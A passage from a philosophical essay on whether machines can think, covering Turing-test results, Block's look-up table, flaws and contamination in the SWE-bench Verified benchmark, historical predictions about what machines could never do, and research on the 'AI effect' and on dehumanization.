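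The persona prompt gave the model instructions on how to present itself, without changing its weights. Interrogators paid more attention to tone, humour, slang and small mistakes than to logic or knowledge, and a machine that answered every question instantly and perfectly would lose the game. The gap between 36 and 73 per cent therefore mostly measures how well the model imitated a person. We can't conclude from the gap or the lower score whether the model thinks.

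In a version of the test with 15-minute conversations, two models stayed above 50 per cent, so GPT-4.5's success wasn't a fluke of one short test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a three-party test in Finland but might not pass in other social settings. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used 1,916 human judges and six tasks, including captioning images and estimating colours.

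Harnad objects that fooling most people for a while is no better than winning the kind of opinion poll that Turing rejected. The lifelong tests he proposes instead would address the problems of short conversations and gullible judges, but another objection applies to behavioural tests of any length.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could hold any conversation without thinking:

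1. Programmers list every conversation that somebody could type in an hour.
2. They keep the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. To be consistent, they might choose replies that one programmer's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
4. The interrogator replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

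Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant but is only passing on someone else's intelligence.

Block concludes only that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, which doesn't rule out machines that think. He says that if people built a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. He would also call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different mental processes.

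Nobody could build the table. With 30 symbols, the number of possible strings of 1,000 characters, which is less than a page of text, is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

That is far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which would still leave about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible strings. Block considers a similar estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour's test and replies that the table only has to be logically possible. This is enough for his argument because a single imaginable exception would refute the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to respond sensibly.

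*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, a table written last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block answers that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, though he was intelligent, and that the programmers could keep updating the table. His answer is convincing if the test consists only of conversation.

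### Maudlin's use of the table

Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI already has general intelligence. In comments at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin used the look-up table to object to the definition they started from. He says that a big enough table could do any task that involves typing, and that nobody would call it intelligent. He considers its impossible size "beside the point" because the argument is about the concept of intelligence.

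Maudlin also argues that we have to consider how an output was produced. We know from our own case what it is like to work something out, and we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to think they do something similar. Part of that reason is knowing that an answer came from a person without a phone. He would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien than for a present-day computer, since the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

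The usual response is that a real system has to compress what it learns and generalise from it. Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits. At one bit per character, it can store at most 1.6 billion strings of 1,000 characters, a tiny share of 10³⁰¹. For almost any new conversation of that length, the model can't have stored the reply, so it must work it out in some way.

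Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an explosion of possibilities. One could therefore define intelligence as responding sensibly without such an explosion. Block points out that this definition refers to what happens inside the machine, so it concedes his point that behaviour alone can't show whether a machine is intelligent. Working out answers without storing them all isn't enough for thought, since a pocket calculator does this for any two ten-digit numbers it adds, about 10²⁰ possible pairs, and it doesn't think.

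Maudlin is right that performance doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it can still be good evidence of it, just as smoke is evidence of fire even though smoke machines exist. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what Chen and colleagues dispute.

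### What would count as evidence

Bayes' rule shows why people can look at the same performance and draw different conclusions. If E is the performance, then

odds that it thinks, after E = odds before E × P(E if it thinks) / P(E if it doesn't).

Suppose someone gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of thinking, or odds of 1 to 9. If evidence E is five times as likely from a thinking machine as from one that doesn't think, the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent. If E is equally likely from both, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

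Maudlin's point about origins affects how strongly behaviour counts as evidence of thinking. A model trained on human writing would probably chat like a person whether or not it thinks, so its chat is weak evidence. A proof that nobody had found before is stronger evidence, because the model couldn't have copied it. It still won't persuade someone who thinks mindless calculation could find the proof just as easily. Searle puts the chance that a program thinks just by running at zero, so no behaviour could raise it.

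| Who | What would support the view that a machine thinks | Could behaviour be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Strong performance in many domains, accumulated over many tests | Yes, as it is with other people |
| Block | Signs that the machine works out its own answers, perhaps by general methods of learning and problem-solving | No |
| Maudlin | Signs that it produces its answers in a way suitably similar to ours | No |
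| Harnad | Doing everything people can do, bodily tasks included, for a lifetime | It is the best test available, but the machine might still feel nothing |
| Searle | Causal powers equivalent to a brain's | No |

Research on what happens inside language models, such as the experiment that replaced Texas with California, is therefore relevant to Block and Maudlin but wouldn't persuade Searle.

### What a score measures

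Anyone who accepts performance as evidence of thinking still has to know what the machine did. Most claims about AI systems rely on benchmark scores, which can mislead if the model has already seen the answers or the marking is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found both problems in one of the best-known programming benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from twelve open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI audited the benchmark after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. It wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the problems.

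OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26 the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault, but the tests also checked the repair of two others. The remaining seven had other flaws.

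The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that models often failed. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, only slightly more than the best models. These flaws make models look worse than they are, so they don't support the sceptics' claim that scores exaggerate ability. But an audit of failures misses tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

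Contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers get into the training data, makes models look better than they are. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Gemini reproduced one fix down to the line numbers when given only the problem's reference number.

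A simple calculation shows why contamination is hard to see in a score. If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction m of the problems and can solve a fraction a of the rest, it scores

m + (1 − m)a.

A model that has memorised 30 per cent of the problems in a test and can solve 60 per cent of the rest will score 72 per cent. A model that has memorised none of them and can solve 72 per cent would get the same score. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies, which found no method of detecting contamination that works reliably in all circumstances.

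They also connect these problems with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down when governments used them for control. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This can happen without cheating. Landgrebe and Smith report that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and luck gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 19 points too high, on average.

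### Better tests

Problems written after a model was trained can't have been in its training data. They may still closely resemble older problems, and a model with a search tool might find the answers online. Testers also need new problems for each new model, because its training data may include the old ones.

Private test sets stay useful for longer. OpenAI recommends benchmarks such as GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check the questions for faults. Keeping a test private doesn't improve the marking. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has both public problems and problems from private code. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released, down from over 70 per cent on the earlier benchmark, but it was deliberately harder, so contamination explains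 only part of the drop. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems.

Checking a proof in a formal language such as Lean makes the marking reliable, as long as somebody confirms that the formal statement is the intended one. A model could still pass by reciting a proof from its training data, unless the problem was previously unsolved. A list of successes doesn't show how often the model fails, so companies also need to publish the number of attempts. No program can check whether a diagnosis was wise or whether a poem is good.

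### Different evidence for the two claims

Even a perfect test would affect the two claims differently. Block notes that "intelligent" in discussions of Turing's test means having thought or reason. The upper-bound claim is about performance, so the look-up table can't be used to defend it. He mentions that it is logically possible for such a table to come into existence without programmers. If one happened to contain proofs that no mathematician could find, it would outperform every mathematician without thinking.

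To refute the upper-bound claim, a machine has to beat the best people on a wide range of new problems, with sound marking and the same rules for both. A score of 81 per cent can't show this unless people have taken the same test. A single total can't show it either if it hides tasks at which people are still ahead.

Performance can refute the claim that machines cannot think only if the claim includes a prediction, such as that a machine without understanding will fail at unfamiliar problems. Once machines solve such problems, a critic can drop the prediction and keep the claim. More test results then won't settle the matter. The remaining questions are how the machine gets its answers and whether thinking requires anything else.

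## Abilities once said to be human-only, and what became of them

People who deny that machines can think have often predicted that machines would fail at particular tasks. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined a machine that looked like a person and copied our movements, and predicted that two tests would still expose it.

The first test is conversation. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, such as one that cries out in pain when touched in a certain place, but not one that arranges words in different ways to answer whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can. The second test is to watch the machine in many kinds of situations. He thought it might do some things better than any of us but would fail at others, which would show that it wasn't acting from understanding.

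Descartes argued that human reason can be used in any situation, whereas a machine needs a separate part for each kind of action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to have enough parts for everything that happens in life. He predicted that no machine would reply sensibly to whatever was said to it, or act as well as people do in every situation. His argument was reasonable for clockwork, but a computer can run any program on the same processor, and a language model doesn't need a new program for each task. Chatbots now give sensible replies to almost anything, so his prediction about conversation has failed. His prediction about action still holds, since no machine can deal with everything in an ordinary person's day, although his argument for it no longer works.

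### Turing's list

In 1950 Turing listed about sixteen things that people said a machine would never do. They included being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He remarked that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the crude machines they had seen. He warned that this kind of reasoning needs a very wide sample. Otherwise we may decide, as most English children do, that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

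Turing answered the claim that machines can't make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of error. A machine with no mechanical faults does exactly what its rules require, but if it draws general conclusions from limited evidence, some of them will be false. The falsehoods that language models invent are errors of this second kind. Turing also thought that the complaint about machines' lack of variety was really about their limited storage, because even a thousand digits had been rare until shortly before he wrote. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has more than a hundred million times that much storage.

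Machines now learn from experience, make mistakes, and use words properly most of the time. Other items on the list, such as falling in love, depend on whether a machine feels anything, which its behaviour would not settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some items are also unfair tests of intelligence, because an intelligent creature from elsewhere in the universe might not like strawberries and might be unable to make a human fall in love with it.

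Turing didn't say who had made these claims, which makes them weaker evidence than claims by named people, because nobody can check how they were worded or whether the speakers meant "never" or only "not soon".

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965) wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He noted that the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

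That sentence describes the programs of 1965 and is not a prediction. But Dreyfus also argued that digital computers lack three human ways of handling information: noticing things at the edge of attention, distinguishing what is essential from what isn't, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought that significant progress in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

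In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt. The game is the subject of *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT researcher Seymour Papert took him to be claiming that computers could play draughts but not chess, and objected that he treated the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the item, and repeat, which takes about 20 steps for a million entries.

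Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Computers with far more capacity did play better chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

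The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, discussed this prediction after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996. He considered it thoroughly disproved already, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone even though it had astonishingly little knowledge of chess. It couldn't work out, for example, whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But he thought Hofstadter was right about the deeper point that it is important to be able to step outside a problem and think about it from a higher level. Kasparov had won by working out where Deep Blue was weak. A year later Deep Blue won the rematch without any such ability, which showed that the ability wasn't necessary for winning at chess. Davis had allowed for this, and held that a reasoner who can step back is immeasurably more creative and adaptable, which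 may be true in general.

Hofstadter later changed his mind not only about chess but also about how soon machines could rival human intelligence. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said he had always thought this was possible in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. Then machines mastered chess and Go, got better at translation, and began writing poetry. He now feared they would soon eclipse people, perhaps in five years or perhaps in twenty.

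Douglas Hofstadter hadn't been easy to persuade. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post about an interview with him, says he had strongly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the interview he still thought that chatbots made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. One had produced a supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that treating systems limited to text as reliable authorities on the world is a deep mistake.

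### Go, translation and the arts

After Deep Blue's victory, some people pointed to Go, which has far more possible moves. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, or even longer. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, in March 2016.

Aaronson jokes that sceptics next demanded a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. He bet his friend Ernest Davis, who had reviewed Hofstadter's book, $100 that AI would manage it by 2026. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

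Machine translation took much longer than its early supporters expected. Dreyfus reports that American government agencies spent about $16 million on it in ten years. He quotes the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who found that researchers had solved the many easy problems but not the few very hard ones.

Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that translation sometimes requires common sense that a computer could not have. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing instrument or a child's enclosure. Readers know immediately, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out. He thought the machine would need an encyclopaedia of everything people know,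 and he dismissed that idea as a fantasy. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from ordinary text, and current chatbots interpret his example easily.

Predictions about the arts are harder to score. Jefferson demanded a sonnet that came from felt emotions, and he didn't rule out a machine that could write one without them. Machines now write sonnets on request, but nobody has a test for whether felt emotions produced them.

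Quality is also hard to judge. Aaronson imagines an AI that produces 5,000 new songs as good as "Yesterday". Most people would say it had matched only the Beatles' technique, and ask whether it could also have decided to write something as unprecedented as "A Day in the Life". But the Beatles changed what listeners wanted from music, so we now judge songs partly by standards they helped to set. A machine that tried something equally new might seem bad. Aaronson adds that he has never wanted to frame an AI picture, however good, because he could always generate a thousand others like it. Being able to make more is a reason to value the picture less, but it doesn't show that a person would have painted a better one.

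### Physical skill and independent research

Some abilities have stayed beyond machines for much longer than chess did. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

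Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving feel easier to us than abstract thought. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so we don't notice how complicated these skills are. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and we find it hard because we are bad at it, not because it is hard in itself. Rodney Brooks made the related point that early AI researchers took intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", which left out tasks like telling a cup from a chair.

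The explanation is plausible but doesn't predict very well. Recognising faces and voices is an ancient skill, yet machines became good at it in the 2010s. The amount of available data seems to matter too. People have put billions of photographs and pages of text online, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel when they fold a shirt. Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, not which ones will be hard. Researchers stop working on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and few attempt tasks that are hard for both, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy for one and hard for the other.

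Robots have acquired some physical skills. Papert made fun of Dreyfus for arguing in a philosophy journal that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against human players. But that robot did only one task at one table, and no robot can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and clean it as reliably as an ordinary adult.

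Independent research may be another such ability. In September 2025 Aaronson said, in a remark Willison quotes, that "Right now" AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper. He was right to limit the claim to the present, because AI systems were writing mathematics papers within about a year. AI may take longer to do independent research in other fields, because no program can check most of their results the way it can check a formal proof.

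| Year | Who | Claim | "Never" or "not soon"? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1637 | Descartes | A machine can't answer whatever anyone says to it | Never | Chatbots did so in the 2020s |
| 1637 | Descartes | It is "morally impossible" for a machine to act well in every situation in life | Never, in practice | Still stands |
| 1949 | Jefferson | No machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" | Never | Machines write sonnets, but nobody can test whether they feel anything |
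| 1960 | Bar-Hillel | "No existing or imaginable program" could tell which kind of pen held the box | Never | Language models did so in the 2020s |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | "No chess program can play even amateur chess" | Not yet | He lost to a program in 1967 |
| 1967 | Dreyfus, as Papert reports him | A computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to play ping-pong | Unclear | A robot won 13 of 29 matches in 2024 |
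| 1979 | Hofstadter | Programs that can beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess programs" | Never | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| 1988 | Moravec | A one-year-old's perception and mobility are "difficult or impossible" for computers | Left open | Machines caught up in much of perception, but not in everyday handling of objects |
| 1997 | Hut | A computer may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | Not soon | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
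| 2025 | Aaronson, quoted by Willison | AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" | Not yet | AI systems had written hundreds in mathematics by October 2026 |

### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have a poor record too. Simon's chess forecast was one of four he made in 1957, and all had failed by 1967. In 1965 he made an even bolder one, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

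| Year | Who | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | After five minutes, an average interrogator will identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time | About 2000 | A careful test met this standard in 2025 |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s |
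| 1957 | Simon | Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed, and critics still disagree |
| 1957 | Simon | Most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Never happened |
| 1960 | Gelernter | Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed by decades |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Still not true |

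Turing also expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but people who say this are still contradicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the programs that entered the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, as easy to detect at the end of the century. The philosopher Jack Copeland has defended Turing on the ground that "about fifty years" doesn't mean exactly fifty, but 75 years have now passed, which is well over fifty.

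Some of this optimism came from misreading early results. The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby praised Herbert Gelernter's geometry program for showing that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, with a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". Dreyfus found that scholars attribute the same proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. He also noticed that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had begun with dramatic success and then run into unexpected difficulty. Papert denied that the field was stagnating and defended Simon as a careful, self-critical writer. Programs were improving, as Papert said, but Dreyfus was right that the forecasts were too optimistic.

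Sceptics who said "not within ten years" in 1957 were right, unlike those who said "never" about chess. Someone who remembers only the second group will think sceptics are always wrong.

### The same argument about animals

People have made similar claims about animals for even longer. Aristotle held that only humans have reason. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) points out that European schools taught this as part of elementary logic until the nineteenth century, using a diagram that classified man as the rational animal.

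Toolmaking was also said to be uniquely human. The anthropologist Kenneth Oakley called his 1949 book *Man the Tool-Maker*. In 1960 Jane Goodall watched wild chimpanzees in what is now Tanzania push grass stems into termite mounds and eat the termites that clung to them. The chimpanzees also stripped the leaves from twigs to make better tools. When she told her mentor, Louis Leakey, he replied that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human.

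Pothos and Widdows report that chimpanzees sometimes finish shaping a tool before they first use it, which suggests they have an idea of the form they need. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects.

Language has held up much better as a difference between humans and other animals. No other animal can pass Descartes's conversation test, although machines now can, nearly four centuries after he proposed it. Descartes applied the test to animals himself, and said that magpies and parrots can utter words but can't show that they mean them. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim. They concluded in 1979 that he was mostly copying his teachers and hadn't learned to form sentences. Chimpanzees can recognise abstract symbols, and dogs understand some words and gestures, but Pothos and Widdows, who think animals share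 the main ingredients of human intelligence, make a single exception for complex language.

Better observation corrected the claims about animals, whereas the claims about machines failed because engineers built new machines. Chimpanzees were making tools long before Goodall arrived, so the people who denied it were wrong about what already existed. By contrast, no machine of 1960 could have beaten a chess champion. Hofstadter was right about the chess programs he knew, but he misjudged what later ones would be like.

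### What the record supports

People are more likely to repeat a claim about what machines cannot do if it turned out to be embarrassing, so the many remembered failures don't show that machines will eventually do everything. Suppose critics have made 100 such claims and machines have refuted 20 of them. If we remember nine in ten of the refuted claims and one in ten of the others, we will remember 18 that failed and 8 that still stand. About 69 per cent of the claims we remember will have failed, compared with 20 per cent of all the claims made.

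One success refutes a claim that machines will never do something, but no number of failures can confirm it. A list of settled "never" claims therefore contains only refuted ones, even if some of the unsettled ones are true. The remaining tasks aren't a random sample either, because they are the ones that have proved hardest for machines. So success at chess is weaker evidence about housework than it would be if researchers had picked both tasks at random. Dreyfus made a similar point in his 1972 book when he said that the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress towards reaching the Moon.

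A safer generalisation covers only tasks that resemble those machines have already mastered. Aaronson makes a prediction he considers falsifiable, that within years AI of the current kind will match or beat the best people at any game or contest that has objective rules and enough examples of play, and that wasn't designed to tell people from machines. Chess, Go and olympiad mathematics fit this description. Cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen, looking after a child and choosing a research question fit it less well, and Aaronson says that objective contests might not cover everything we care about.

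The record doesn't suggest that machines have no limits. Papert accepted that they have some, since no program can determine whether any given statement of elementary logic is valid. He added that people can't do this either, and that knowing a limit exists is no help without knowing where it is.

The record shows why lists of particular tasks are weak evidence for a limit on machines. Several people who said machines would never do a task had a reason, usually that they could think of only one way to do it. Descartes assumed a machine would need a separate part for every action. Bar-Hillel assumed somebody would have to give it an encyclopaedia, and Hofstadter assumed it would need general intelligence to win at chess. In each case engineers found another way. Someone who now says that robots will never do housework, or that AI will never do independent research, would have to explain why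 no method could work, and the failures of today's systems can't show that.

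## Why the standard for thinking keeps changing

When engineers do find another way to perform a task, critics often say that the task never needed thought. This tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good draughts or solve a simple problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Rodney Brooks similarly complained to *Wired* in 2002 that every time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people decide it is just a computation.

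McCorduck's critics change their minds when a machine succeeds, whereas Brooks's change theirs when somebody understands how it succeeded. Turing had made Brooks's point in 1948. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that we are little tempted to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict. One person might therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

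When Deep Blue succeeded at chess, its engineers knew how it searched. Language models can find proofs, but nobody can explain in detail how they do it, and critics still call them mere predictors. Either the AI effect doesn't require understanding how a machine works, or knowing how engineers trained a model feels to many people like knowing how it works.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that people want to feel special, so they change the standard to exclude machines. If so, we would expect them to think less of a task no matter how a machine does it, and not to hold other people to the new standard. The other explanation is that we learn something about a task each time a machine succeeds at it. If so, we would expect our opinion of the task to depend on how the machine did it, and people with no pride at stake to change their minds too. We would also expect people to sometimes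 think more of a task, as they did when seeing and walking proved harder for machines than researchers had expected.

Krašovec has a different explanation, drawing on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other. A machine that acts intelligently therefore seems self-aware. People are sure that it isn't, so they escape the contradiction by denying that it is intelligent. Krašovec thinks this is why users grew attached to ELIZA while critics dismiss far more capable systems. Users could treat ELIZA's awareness as a game, as they would a puppet's.

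By 1981 Searle and Block had both argued that even faultless conversation wouldn't prove that a machine thinks, so neither had to change his standard when chatbots became fluent. Krašovec therefore overstates his case when he writes that the denials of machine thought always come after the fact, though this may be true of some critics.

### How news about AI changes people's opinions

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a similar effect in the general public in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using language and recognising faces, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs and feeling love. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each trait. Respondents rated humans higher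 on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

About 800 people took part in the main test. Half read an article about the AI revolution, and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI then rated the distinctive traits as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin ran further studies to rule out other explanations, such as readers reacting to the way an article made something nonhuman seem human, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect kept appearing, even when the researchers simply told participants that AI was improving.

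These results only partly support the idea that people protect their sense of being special. Santoro and Monin had expected participants who read about AI to also downgrade the traits humans share with it, such as logic and language. But in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that participants rated those traits as no less essential than before. McCorduck's critics, by contrast, said that what the machine had done wasn't thinking. The participants were also asked what makes us human rather than what counts as thinking, so someone could decide that love matters more than they had thought and still believe that chess takes intelligence.

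Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened. Feeling threatened doesn't always make people reject machines. In an experiment reported in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants who believed that robots could have conscious minds saw them as a greater threat to human distinctiveness. But they expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots, and were more interested in having one as a companion.

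### When machines lower people's view of people

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that machines can also change how much humanity people see in one another. In one study, 280 people read an article that either described AI as astonishingly good at understanding and responding to emotions or stressed its limits. They then rated AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed and mature human being).

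| | Read that AI is good with emotions | Read that AI is poor with emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of AI | 41 | 27 |
| Average position of a person | 78 | 83 |
| Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |

Kim and McGill call this "assimilation-induced dehumanization". Seeing AI as more like people led participants to see people as a little more like machines. In another study, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. About 50 per cent donated it after reading about a virtual assistant that summarised customers' details, compared with 37 per cent after reading about one that adapted to customers' emotions.

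A therapy program that responded to feelings lowered people's view of humanity, but intelligence alone didn't have this effect. A program that made expert medical diagnoses left their view about the same.

The effect reversed when a machine's abilities were far beyond ours. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of the same robot either dancing, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or doing parkour. When the description of the robot was ordinary, the dance viewers dehumanised people more than the parkour viewers did (3.32 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale). When the description added infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, the dance viewers dehumanised people less (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill's explanation is that a robot with X-ray vision is clearly not human, so people seem more human by comparison.

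People probably weren't simply defending their rank, because then a socially skilled machine should have made them think more highly of humanity, and an obviously superior one should have been more threatening. Kim and McGill also measured how threatened participants felt by the robot, and controlling for this didn't change the result. The differences are small, though, and the researchers measured them within minutes of showing participants a video or an article.

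These studies are all about public opinion. They can help explain why the claim that machines cannot think is popular, but they don't show that any argument for it is bad. Even if Searle had been terrified of computers, his premises would be no less likely to be true. People who say machines can think have motives too, since a company that sells AI gains when its customers call the product intelligent.

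### The case for honest revision

A sign of intelligence that works for people may not work for machines. Pothos and Widdows report that people's scores on intelligence tests predict their job performance and academic success. The tests work because human abilities tend to go together, so somebody who solves written problems well can usually do many other things well. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines, but not a reason to doubt that grandmasters think.

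Krašovec himself makes this kind of revision. He says that early AI programs were unintelligent because they only applied preset rules, whereas systems that learn from data make their own decisions. McCorduck's critics also denied that early programs were thinking. If Krašovec has a good reason for calling those programs unintelligent, some of the critics may have had a good reason too.

François Chollet gave a general reason for the changing standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, rather than skill at a task. Engineers can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people, which Pothos and Widdows trace to Raymond Cattell. In 1943, Cattell separated fluid abilities, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised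 ones such as vocabulary.

Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks, but at its centre is the ratio

difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience).

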